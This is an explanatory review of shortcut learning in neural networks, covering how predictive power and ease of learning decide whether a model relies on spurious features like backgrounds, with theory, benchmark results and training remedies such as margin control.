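# When does avoiding the simplest shortcut make learned models more robust out of distribution?

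## Shortcuts, intended features, and the difference between easy and predictive

Shortcut learning occurs when a model bases its answers on a property of the data that accompanies the right answer during training but not reliably afterwards. The best-known cases come from neural networks, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many of them. Networks that classified cows well in ordinary photographs failed when the cow was not on grass, because they had been relying on the grass. A network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans did badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, and could guess fairly well from how common pneumonia was there.

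Several training methods try to keep a model from relying on shortcuts by steering it away from whatever it learns most easily, on the assumption that the easy property is unreliable. But a property that is easy to learn can also predict the answer well. Whether avoiding it helps depends on how easily the model learns it, how well it predicts the answer, and whether it still does so once the model is in use.

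### One task and two rules

Suppose a designer wants a network to tell cows from camels in photographs by the animal's shape (the example and its numbers are invented). The training set has 1,000 images, half of each animal. Shape is the *intended feature*, which papers also call the core, robust, invariant or signal feature. Cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, so the background also predicts the label. A feature that is correlated with the label in training but not reliably in use is a *shortcut*, also called a spurious feature or bias attribute. The images alone don't determine which feature is intended, because people define the task, a point Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) make in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

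The background matches the label in 950 of the 1,000 images, and the shape matches it in all of them. The 950 are *aligned* examples, where the shortcut gives the right label, and the other 50 are *conflicting* examples, where it gives the wrong one. Predicting "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand therefore scores 95%, while predicting from shape scores 100%.

The network now classifies photographs from zoos, where the background agrees with the label half the time. The background rule's accuracy drops from 95% to 50%, no better than guessing between two equally common animals, while the shape rule stays at 100%. The zoo photographs are *out of distribution*, meaning that they come from a different distribution than the training images, here one where the background no longer predicts the label. On new photographs from the original source, the background rule would have scored about 95% again,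 so testing on them would not have revealed the problem. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that succeed on test data like the training data but fail on data that differ systematically.

Their demonstration uses images of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network classified similar images easily, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the class. At least three rules fitted the training images: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

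### Predictive power and ease of learning

*Predictive power* is how well a feature alone predicts the label on the training distribution. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call it predictivity. For a label y coded as −1 or +1 and a feature value z, they define it as Pr(y = sign(z)), the probability that the feature has the same sign as the label. In the cows and camels example, it is 0.95 for background and 1.00 for shape. Anyone with the labels and feature values can calculate it by counting, without training a model.

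*Ease of learning*, which Hermann and colleagues call availability, is how readily a given network and training procedure pick up a feature, apart from how well the feature predicts. It can't be determined by counting. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes availability as much harder to define uniquely, and reviews quite different candidates for what makes a feature available: coarse, slowly varying patterns; features that a linear readout can recover from an untrained network; features that depend on a low-dimensional projection of the input; and features that a short program can compute. Hermann and colleagues avoid the problem of definition by manipulating the input, either scaling a feature up or passing it through layers of nonlinear transformation. In an image, scaling a feature up amounts to giving it more pixels, which they suggest is why backgrounds might be so available.

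How easy a feature is to learn also depends on the model. The network in the stars-and-moons demonstration was fully connected, with a separate weight for every position in the image. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere, could not have used the position shortcut, as Geirhos and colleagues note, even though position would have been just as predictive.

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) report an experiment that separates how easy a property is to learn from how well it predicts the label. They coloured handwritten digits so that each of the ten digits had its own colour in 99% of the training images. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the colour, then tested both on images in which digit and colour were unrelated. The colour network scored 99.97%. The digit network scored 50.34%, compared with 96.41%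 when the training images had no such correlation. (Following colour alone would have given 10%, so the network had learned something about digits.) In both cases the target property predicts the label perfectly and the other property predicts it 99% of the time, so predictive power cannot explain the difference. Nam and colleagues attribute it to colour being easier to learn than digit, so that the correlation does harm when colour is the shortcut ("malignant" bias) but not when digit is ("benign" bias). However, they infer which property is easier from these same results, so the experiment is firm evidence that something besides predictive power matters, but weaker evidence about what that something is.

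A shortcut's availability and predictivity are not fully independent either. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied the correlation between a shortcut and the true label and found that the shortcut's measured availability rose with the correlation, so a shortcut may be easier to learn because it predicts the label better.

Definitions of "shortcut" differ in what they assume about how easy and how predictive a shortcut is, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) says the field still has no unified definition. Hermann and colleagues define the shortcut as the more available and less predictive of two features. Their definition guarantees the *predictive inequality*, which is the assumption that the intended feature predicts the training labels better than the shortcut, so that fit to the data can tell them apart. Under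 a definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which concerns the automatic choice of algorithms, a shortcut carries information about the target in training that the intended feature lacks, and carries none in deployment. The grass and sand above would not be shortcuts under this definition, because the shape always predicts the label correctly and the background adds no information. The broader definition, a feature whose link to the label is unreliable, assumes nothing about ease or predictive power, so it is better suited to testing whether the shortcut is in fact easier or less predictive.

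*Ordinary training*, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss on the training set, where the loss is a penalty for wrong or unsure answers. It does not correct for shortcuts. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of networks trained this way to rely on simple features even when more complex ones predict as well or better. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), gives backgrounds as an example of a simple pattern and the object's meaning as an example of a complex one.

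### When the shortcut predicts better

In the cows and camels example, suppose that the people who labelled the images made mistakes, perhaps by relying on the scenery when the animal was blurred. Shape now agrees with the recorded label in only 900 of the 1,000 images, while the background still agrees in 950. Because the background is now the better predictor, a training procedure that optimizes only for fit will favour it, however hard or easy it is to learn. In the zoo, with labels just as noisy, the background rule again scores 50% and the shape rule 90%. Avoiding the background therefore raises accuracy in the zoo by 40 percentage points, even though using it fits the training data better.

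If shape stays at 90% and the background is as reliable in use as it was in training, the background rule scores 95% and the shape rule 90%, so avoiding the background lowers accuracy by five points. A rule that uses both features also scores 95% (provided the errors fall equally on both animals), because the background is more likely to be right where the two disagree. These scores are measured against the recorded labels, mistakes included, so a designer who cares about the actual animal may not mind losing the five points. But in general a correlation that holds up in use is evidence. Hermann and colleagues note that when the two features are correlated, the statistically optimal classifier relies on the shortcut to some degree, so they count only the reliance beyond that as bias.

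The table gives each rule's accuracy in use and the change, in percentage points, from avoiding the easier feature. The change is calculated assuming that the network would otherwise have used only the easier feature and that the correction moves it entirely to the other one.

| Better predictor in training | Shortcut's link in use | Background rule | Shape rule | Change if the shortcut is easier | Change if the shortcut is harder |
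|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (100% against 95%) | Broken | 50% | 100% | +50 | −50 |
| Shape (100% against 95%) | Intact | 95% | 100% | +5 | −5 |
| Background (95% against 90%) | Broken | 50% | 90% | +40 | −40 |
| Background (95% against 90%) | Intact | 95% | 90% | −5 | +5 |

Real networks mix features, so these figures are closer to limits than to forecasts. In the first row, an ordinary network might already rely on shape because shape fits better, leaving nothing to gain. The last column matters as much as the one before it, because if the intended feature is the easy one, a method that avoids the easy feature pushes the network towards the shortcut.

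The table omits the case where all 1,000 training images are aligned. The two rules would then fit equally well, and it would be impossible to tell from the training set alone which was the shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) objects that the formal definition by Ye and colleagues leaves this case out because it does not cover correlations with a coefficient of one.

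### The standard datasets

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of image datasets. *Colored MNIST* uses images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and has two very different versions. The swap experiment uses the ten-class version. Nam and colleagues pair each digit with a colour in 95% to 99.5% of the 60,000 training images and give each remaining image one of the other nine colours. The label is the digit, so the intended feature predicts the label perfectly.

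The two-class version, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), reverses that. The label says whether the digit is 0–4 or 5–9, but a random quarter of the labels are flipped, so the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time. Colour, red or green, matches the label after flipping in 80% of one training set, 90% of another, and only 10% of the test set. A network trained in the ordinary way was 87.4% accurate on the training data and 17.1% accurate on the test data, while one trained on grey images was 73.0% accurate on the test data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the task to two bits, one for digit and one for colour, much like the cows and camels example. Ordinary training on this version gives a predictor that is wrong 90% of the time once the colour link reverses.

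*Corrupted CIFAR-10* contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and most photographs of each kind have a type of image damage specific to that kind. One variant uses damage such as fog, snow and pixelation, and another uses types of noise and blur. The share of aligned images again ranges from 95% to 99.5%.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built *Waterbirds* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. *CelebA* is a collection of celebrity faces, and nobody set its correlations by hand. The usual task is to tell blond hair from dark, with gender as the shortcut, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Researchers still use these benchmarks.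 *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds, CelebA and a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

### Why average accuracy hides the failure

Each combination of class and shortcut value forms a group. The cow and camel images form four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on sand and camels on grass. If the 50 conflicting images are split evenly between cows and camels, the groups contain 475, 25, 475 and 25 images. The background rule misclassifies only the images in the two small groups, but it misclassifies all of them. Its average accuracy is therefore 95%, while its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is zero. Computing worst-group accuracy requires *group labels*, annotations that give each example's shortcut value in addition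 to its class.

The same thing happens with real networks. After ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.3% average test accuracy on Waterbirds and 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The rare groups are too small to affect the average much. A model that misclassified every blond man would lose less than one point on a test set with the same mix of groups as the training set. Training accuracy didn't reveal the problem either. It was at least 99.9% even for the worst group, because these networks are large enough to fit the conflicting examples one by one without learning a rule that carries over to new ones.

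Average accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted. The Waterbirds test set has as many landbirds on water as on land, and likewise for waterbirds, so Sagawa and colleagues reweight the group scores to match the training proportions. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) shows how much the weighting matters for ordinary models. On Waterbirds, these models scored 98.1% with the training proportions, 88.1% with groups weighted equally and 70.7% on the worst group. On CelebA, the corresponding scores were 95.3%, 81.2% and 44.9%. Nam and colleagues use an equal weighting of this kind, which they call unbiased accuracy, and also report accuracy on conflicting examples alone.

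Worst-group accuracy is sensitive to how the model is trained. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training on Waterbirds after a single pass through the data, average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.8%, while worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 6.7%. The measure also doesn't capture the effect of changes within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the composition of the minority groups, for example the mix of bird species, and the worst-group accuracy of one rival method that had scored slightly higher on the original data dropped by about 34.7%.

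## How training comes to favour the easier feature

Ordinary networks often relied on the shortcut in Waterbirds and CelebA, even though the bird and the hair predict the label better, as shape does in the cows and camels example. This is partly because of how training proceeds. Networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change with each weight, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats. Whatever a network learns early changes the gradients from which it learns everything else.

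### How an easy feature weakens the gradient for a harder one

In a task with two classes, coded −1 and +1, the network gives each example a score. The example's *margin* m is its label times its score, so it is positive when the answer is right and large when the network is also confident. The usual loss, called logistic loss or cross-entropy, is log(1 + e^−m). Its slope has size 1/(1 + e^m), and this factor scales the example's contribution to the gradient. The factor falls from 0.5 at m = 0 to about 0.018 at m = 4, so an example that the network already classifies this confidently has about one twenty-eighth of its original influence on the weights, including the weights for features the network has not learned yet.

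Suppose all margins start at zero in the cows and camels example, and shape is equally clear in every image. Each image then contributes 0.5 to the gradient on the shape weight, for a total of 500. If the background raises the margins of the 950 aligned images to 4, their contribution drops from 475 to about 17. The 50 conflicting images then have margins of −4 and contribute about 49, because the network gets them badly wrong, so the total gradient falls from 500 to about 66.

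If the network could rely only on the background, the background weight would stop growing before that point. Aligned images increase the weight and conflicting images decrease it, and the two effects balance when e^m = 950/50 = 19, at a margin of about 2.9. The gradient on shape is then 95, less than a fifth of its starting value, and half of it comes from the conflicting images. The network would still learn shape, but more slowly. However, a large network can memorise the 50 conflicting images from incidental details. Those images then no longer limit the background weight, so it keeps growing and the gradient on shape shrinks towards zero.

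*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the name *gradient starvation* for a related effect, in which the most frequent features slow the learning of the least frequent ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues extended the idea to features of different strength. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout, a different optimiser and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

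Pezeshki and colleagues also prove that a stronger feature can starve a weaker one. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of two features, and z₂ the network's response to feature 2 at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0, that is, if making feature 1 stronger leaves the network less responsive to feature 2. This happens whenever s₁ is larger than s₂ and the two features are weakly coupled, in a network so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its weights. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" here mixes how predictive a feature is with how available it is. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a network would favour an easy feature over a more predictive one.

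Starvation isn't always harmful. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that if the dominant feature is as reliable in use as in training, leaving the weaker ones unlearned may protect the network from overfitting. They compare the harmful case to learning chess from a book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Learning to follow the arrows is a problem only because training then no longer pushes the network to learn chess.

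### Networks that ignore a perfect predictor

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets where they controlled the simplicity and predictive power of each feature. They defined a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. A linear coordinate has one class at positive values and the other at negative values, so the boundary needs one piece. A 5-slab coordinate has the classes in five alternating bands, so the boundary needs four. One of their datasets had 50 coordinates, one linear and the rest 5-slab, and each predicted the label perfectly on its own.

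To see which coordinates a trained network used, they replaced the values of some coordinates with random ones unrelated to the label. When they randomised all the 5-slab coordinates at once, the network still ranked every positive example above every negative one, and its scores barely changed. Randomising the linear coordinate reduced the ranking to chance. They found the same pattern in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and in a wide network given 249 complex coordinates and a single linear one. When they removed the linear coordinate, the networks learned the slabs and scored 100%, so the slabs were not too hard for them.

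The image version stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone, and randomising the photographs changed nothing. This result is a little less surprising than the one with slabs, because the networks could also classify more accurately using the simple feature. A network trained on only the photographs got 95.4% of them right, while the digits allowed 100%.

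In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues made the complex features more predictive than the simple one. They made the linear coordinate ambiguous for 10% of the points, which limited it to 95% accuracy, and combined it with 7-slab coordinates that were each 100% predictive. The networks scored about 94% to 95% on test data and fell to 50% when the linear coordinate was randomised. They did not use the slabs, even though the slabs predicted the labels better and the same networks reached 100% when trained on the slabs alone. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, more than the linear coordinate can explain, so the networks had presumably memorised many of the ambiguous points.

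The paper's theorem covers only early training. It shows that a network with one hidden layer puts far more weight on a linear coordinate than on a 3-slab one after a small, fixed number of steps. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that an early bias does not explain why the network fails to learn the better feature later. Starvation followed by memorisation is one possible explanation, because together they remove the errors from which the network could have learned the slabs.

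### Scale, depth and nonlinearity

The slabs are harder than the linear coordinate because of the shape of the boundary they need. Hermann and colleagues mostly varied something plainer, the scale of each feature in the input, and measured the effect against a statistical ideal. After training a model on two features, they probe it with n = 900 combinations of feature values on an even grid. Write z_s for the shortcut, z_c for the intended feature and ŷ for the prediction, coded here as 0 or 1. The model's reliance on the shortcut is

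reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ · sign(z_c)| )

Reliance is +1 for a model that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the intended feature. The *shortcut bias* is the model's reliance minus that of the optimal classifier for the same data. For instance, if the optimal classifier's reliance is −0.3 and a network's is 0.2, the network's shortcut bias is 0.5.

When both features had a predictive power of 0.9, networks favoured the one with the larger scale. With enough scaling, they favoured the shortcut even when it was the worse predictor. At a predictive power of 0.85 for the shortcut and a scale 64 times that of the intended feature, the bias grew as Hermann and colleagues added layers. They then compared networks with a single hidden layer. If the hidden units were linear, passing their input on unchanged, the network showed relatively little bias. With ReLU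 units, which set negative values to zero, or with smooth tanh units, it was clearly biased. (The choice of activation function and optimiser can also change which feature a network favours.)

Their theory gives a formula for the trade-off. Let a be a feature's scale and μ the distance of each class average from zero before scaling, which is larger for a more predictive feature. In an approximation to a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, the output is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ. A predictive power of 0.9 corresponds to μ ≈ 1.28 and one of 0.85 to μ ≈ 1.04, so the output is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once its scale is more than about 1.24 times that of the other. In the linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal. The formula is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size, because it depends on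 several simplifications and the difference between the features only appears in the ninth derivative of the measure they analyse.

The same effect appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and trained ResNet-18, a common image network, to classify them. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. On images from Waterbirds, the network also relied on the background more than an optimal classifier would. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour improved accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background. These changes are more direct evidence that the background was too available, because without them availability has to be inferred from the reliance that predictive power doesn't explain.

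### How a perfect, equally simple feature can still lose

Simplicity cannot fully explain why models favour shortcuts either. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) point out that most explanations assume a task that is hard in some way, because the intended feature either predicts the label imperfectly or has a more complicated boundary. They set out to explain why models also fail on "easy-to-learn" tasks, which have neither difficulty. In these tasks, the intended feature predicts the label perfectly, the shortcut takes one of two values and is independent of the intended feature within each class, and the two features occupy separate parts of the input. They study linear classifiers, for which both features are equally simple.

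In the simplest such task, the intended feature equals the label y and the shortcut is +B or −B, usually with the same sign as y. There are four kinds of point, just as cows and camels can each appear on grass or sand. When a straight boundary can separate the data, gradient descent converges, in direction, to the *max-margin* classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. With weights w₁ on the intended feature and w₂ on the shortcut, points where the shortcut has the same sign as y require w₁ + Bw₂ ≥ 1, and points where it has the opposite sign require w₁ − Bw₂ ≥ 1. The smallest solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the shortcut should get no weight. But Nagarajan and colleagues found otherwise when they added a two-valued "background colour" to features computed from real handwritten digits. As they strengthened the colour's correlation with the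 label in training, a max-margin classifier did steadily worse on data with the colours reversed.

"Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization" attributes classifiers' reliance on shortcuts to two kinds of skew. The first, *geometric skew*, changes the max-margin solution itself. In real data with many dimensions, classifying more examples by the intended features generally takes larger weights. A classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for the many examples where it agrees with the label, then adjusting for the few where it doesn't.

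The *statistical skew* affects how long training takes to reach the max-margin solution. In the task with four kinds of point, suppose that 95% of the examples are aligned and that the loss is e^−m, where m is the margin. This loss behaves like the logistic loss at large margins. The shortcut's contribution to the margin, s, settles where 0.95e^−s = 0.05e^s, at s = ½ ln 19 ≈ 1.47. The intended feature's contribution keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time. It reaches ten times the shortcut's contribution only after the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate reaches several million. The classifier classifies all four kinds of point correctly long before then, but it would still misclassify an unusual conflicting example whose intended feature contributed less than 1.47. With equal numbers of aligned and conflicting examples, s would be zero. Nagarajan and colleagues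 prove that, in their easy tasks, linear models do not rely on the shortcut without either skew.

Puli and colleagues give a starker example: a linear model depends more on a shortcut than on a perfect feature, even though the shortcut adds no information. Each input has three parts: the label itself, a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time and is scaled up by a factor of 10, and 298 coordinates of random noise. They trained the model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Training accuracy was 100%, with a loss of around one billionth, but test accuracy was below 40% and remained worse than guessing after 50,000 passes through the training data. The model was about 90% accurate on test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% accurate on the rest.

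This happens because the max-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Because of the scaling, the shortcut can give an aligned example that margin with a weight of only 0.1, while the perfect feature needs a weight of 1. Each example also has its own noise pattern, so the model can fit the conflicting examples by adding weights that match their patterns. This raises their margins in proportion to the number of noise coordinates, d, while the disturbance to other examples grows only with √d. If d is large enough, using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions takes smaller weights than relying on the perfect feature.

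Their theorem assumes a strong, large-scale shortcut, conflicting examples that make up less than a tenth of the data, and enough noise dimensions per conflicting example. Under these conditions, with high probability, the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature and gets at most half of new conflicting examples right. The theorem does not require the model to have more weights than training examples, a condition emphasised in other explanations of shortcut learning.

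Hermann and colleagues, by contrast, found little bias in linear networks. But their classes overlapped, and their data had no noise dimensions beyond the two features, so a linear model had no way to memorise exceptions. Whether a linear model relies on an easy shortcut therefore depends on the data as well as the model.

### Keeping the margins even

If large margins on aligned examples cause the problem, one remedy is to limit them. Pezeshki and colleagues replace weight decay with a penalty on the network's squared scores, which they call *spectral decoupling*. In their linearised theory, the penalty removes the coupling through which learning one feature suppresses the learning of another. By keeping margins moderate, it stops the logistic factor from becoming very small, so examples that the shortcut already fits continue to contribute to the gradient.

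On the two-class Colored MNIST, spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. The network still used colour. When Pezeshki and colleagues erased the digits and left only the reversed colours, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network, but it was much less confident. With the digit present, its shape could outweigh the colour. However, they tuned all the methods on the test data, as is usual for this dataset, and they warn that this would not be possible in general. The result shows that the penalty can change what a network learns, but not that one could find the right setting without knowing how the colours will change.

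Puli and colleagues arrive at the same penalty through a different argument. A model that relies only on a perfect feature can give every training example the same margin, whereas one that relies on the shortcut tends to give aligned examples larger margins than conflicting ones. They prove that in their linear task, with fewer input dimensions than training examples, the only classifier with equal margins on all examples is the one that uses the perfect feature alone. They therefore propose *margin control*, a family of four losses, including spectral decoupling, that fall as a margin grows to some threshold and rise beyond it. They argue that their account better explains why spectral decoupling works, because it works in their linear task even though an assumption behind the starvation theorem fails there.

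The table shows their worst-group accuracies, averaged over two runs. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, where mentions of demographic groups are the shortcut. *Just Train Twice* and *Correct-n-Contrast* both train an ordinary model first and use its behaviour to guess which examples conflict with the shortcut. Neither uses group labels in training, but researchers usually choose the settings using a separate validation set that has group labels. For the results in the lower half of the table, Puli and colleagues chose the settings without group labels, using average accuracy with the classes weighted equally.

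| Group labels for choosing settings | Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Ordinary training | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Yes | Just Train Twice | 75.2% | 71.7% | 69.9% |
| Yes | Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1% | 68.0% | 68.8% |
| Yes | Margin control (range of four losses) | 79.4–82.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 67.8–69.9% |
| No | Ordinary training | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
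| No | Just Train Twice | 53.3% | 71.7% | 53.4% |
| No | Correct-n-Contrast | 67.8% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| No | Margin control (range of four losses) | 70.3–76.7% | 74.5–78.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

All four losses beat ordinary training on every dataset, and without group labels they also beat the two-stage methods. These results come from only two runs, though, and ordinary training's scores on CelebA had a standard deviation of 9.4 points when group labels were used to choose the settings.

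The size of the gain also depends heavily on the baseline. Pezeshki and colleagues reported that spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 40.4% to 83.2%, using a variant with four settings to tune. Puli and colleagues obtained a similar 81.4% with the same kind of penalty, but their ordinary training reached 72.8% after they tuned its learning rate and weight decay with group labels. Ordinary training with better settings can thus achieve most of the apparent 43-point gain. Puli and colleagues suggest that a large learning rate and strong weight decay themselves keep margins from growing, and the loss curves from two of their runs fit that explanation.

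The argument for equal margins also assumes that the intended feature always predicts the label correctly, which is the strongest form of the predictive inequality. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a classifier based on shape alone gives those images negative margins, so equal margins no longer identify it. Puli and colleagues restrict their claim to what they call perception tasks, where the label is a function of something visible in the input.

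### A nonlinear network trained on fresh examples

Memorisation plays a large part in these explanations, but LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) show in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a network can come to favour a shortcut without it. They analyse a two-layer ReLU network that trains on fresh examples at every step, so it never sees the same one twice. They also train both layers together and avoid the linear approximation of the network that many earlier proofs used.

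An input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match (exclusive-or, or XOR). This XOR is the intended feature, which predicts the label perfectly but is quadratic. Neither value predicts the label on its own, so the network has to combine them. The third value is the shortcut, a linear feature that equals the label except in a fraction λ of examples, the conflicting examples. The remaining values are noise.

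Each hidden unit has an incoming weight for the shortcut and an outgoing weight to the output. In the first of three training phases, which is very short, these two weights come to have the same sign in every unit. Each then reinforces the other, so the shortcut weight grows exponentially in the second phase. The XOR weights also grow exponentially at a similar rate, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of the second phase, the network predicts almost entirely from the shortcut, although nothing has actively suppressed the XOR weights.

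Starvation begins in the last and longest phase. Aligned examples now have large margins, so the shortcut weight grows more slowly. The XOR weights hardly grow at all, because their growth shrinks by a factor exponential in the average size of those margins. According to the theorem, accuracy tends to 100% on aligned examples and to 0% on conflicting ones as d increases. This happens even when there is enough training data, up to logarithmic factors, for the same kind of network to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

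The theorem requires the fraction of conflicting examples to shrink faster than 1/log d as the input size d grows. Otherwise, the shortcut weight would stop growing before the end of the last phase, when the average margin reached ln((1 − λ)/λ). This limit is 2.9 for λ = 0.05, the same share of conflicting examples as in the cows and camels calculation. Waterbirds and CelebA have a fixed share of conflicting examples, so the theorem describes an extreme version of the problem. It also covers only two-layer networks with inputs of ±1, one intended feature and one shortcut.

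LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only preliminary evidence that a network can still learn XOR when a large enough constant share of examples conflicts with the shortcut. In simulations with ten hidden units and d = 100, the XOR weights remained suppressed when 10% of examples were conflicting. With larger shares, the shortcut weights grew and then shrank, and several units began to learn XOR after about 500 steps. With 50 units and a large enough share, the network eventually classified both aligned and conflicting examples perfectly.

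LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse an idealised model of a single unit, in which the intended feature, XOR, always overtakes the shortcut eventually. XOR's growth rate is 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the fraction of conflicting examples. The rate is about 0.28 with 5% conflicting examples and 0.09 with 1%, so making them five times rarer slows the learning of XOR about threefold. This calculation ignores the effect of the growing XOR weight on the margins, and there is still no proof for a whole network. In the simulations, some hidden units came to represent XOR while others kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that this division agrees with earlier experiments on Boolean functions by Qiu and colleagues.

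## Is the shortcut usually the easier feature?

Most of these explanations depend on the shortcut being easier to learn than the intended feature, and so do methods that steer a model away from whatever it learns first. This is hard to check because the usual evidence that a shortcut is easy is that a network relied on it, and ease is supposed to explain that reliance.

### Exchanging the target and the shortcut

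In the swap experiment on Colored MNIST, the correlation hurt accuracy only when colour was the shortcut. Nam and colleagues found the same asymmetry on both variants of Corrupted CIFAR-10 when they swapped the roles of object and image damage. The table shows accuracy on test images where the two properties are unrelated.

| Dataset | Property to name | Correlated property | Trained with the correlation | Trained without it |
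|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Colored MNIST | Digit | Colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, variant 1 | Damage | Object | 98.34% | 99.62% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, variant 1 | Object | Damage | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, variant 2 | Damage | Object | 98.64% | 99.80% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, variant 2 | Object | Damage | 21.07% | 79.65% |

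A network that relied only on the damage would get 10% of the objects right, so the networks that scored 21% to 23% had learned little about objects. In the "benign" direction, networks trained to name the damage also lost a little over one point on both variants.

The last column gives a rough independent check on Nam and colleagues' interpretation that a bias is malignant when its shortcut is easier to learn. With no correlation to exploit, the same kind of network learned colour better than digits and damage much better than objects. Final accuracy is not the same as speed of learning, though, and some of the small photographs may be hard to identify.

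The course of training fits the interpretation too. When the shortcut was malignant, the loss on aligned examples fell quickly towards zero, while the loss on conflicting examples first rose and began to fall only after the aligned loss was nearly gone. When the shortcut was benign, the two losses were almost indistinguishable. The initial rise suggests that the network was learning a rule that gave wrong answers on the conflicting examples, which is what one would expect if it picked up colour before shape. (This contrast is the basis of the training method that Nam and colleagues propose.)

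### Measuring difficulty before the features compete

A cleaner test measures how hard each feature is on its own, then uses this to predict which one a network will use when it has both. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) did this in *Beyond Distribution Shift* using *prediction depth*, the number of layers a network needs to reach its final answer. At each layer of a trained network, they classify an image using the training images with the most similar internal representations. The image's prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this classification stops changing. The average depth over a dataset measures how difficult the task is for that network.

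Murali and colleagues then stacked pairs of images vertically, as Shah and colleagues had done with digits and photographs. The upper image was the shortcut and the lower one was the intended feature. Both predicted the label perfectly in training, but they differed in how easy they were to learn. After training ResNet-18 on each combination, they blanked out the upper image and measured accuracy on the lower one. There were two classes, so chance accuracy was 50%.

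| Shortcut (mean depth) | Intended feature (mean depth) | Accuracy with the shortcut blanked out |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 98.95% |
| Handwritten digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.75% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5) | 98.30% |
| Handwritten digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5) | 50.48% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Handwritten digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Characters marked with a white patch (1.1) | Handwritten digits (2.2) | 68.78% |

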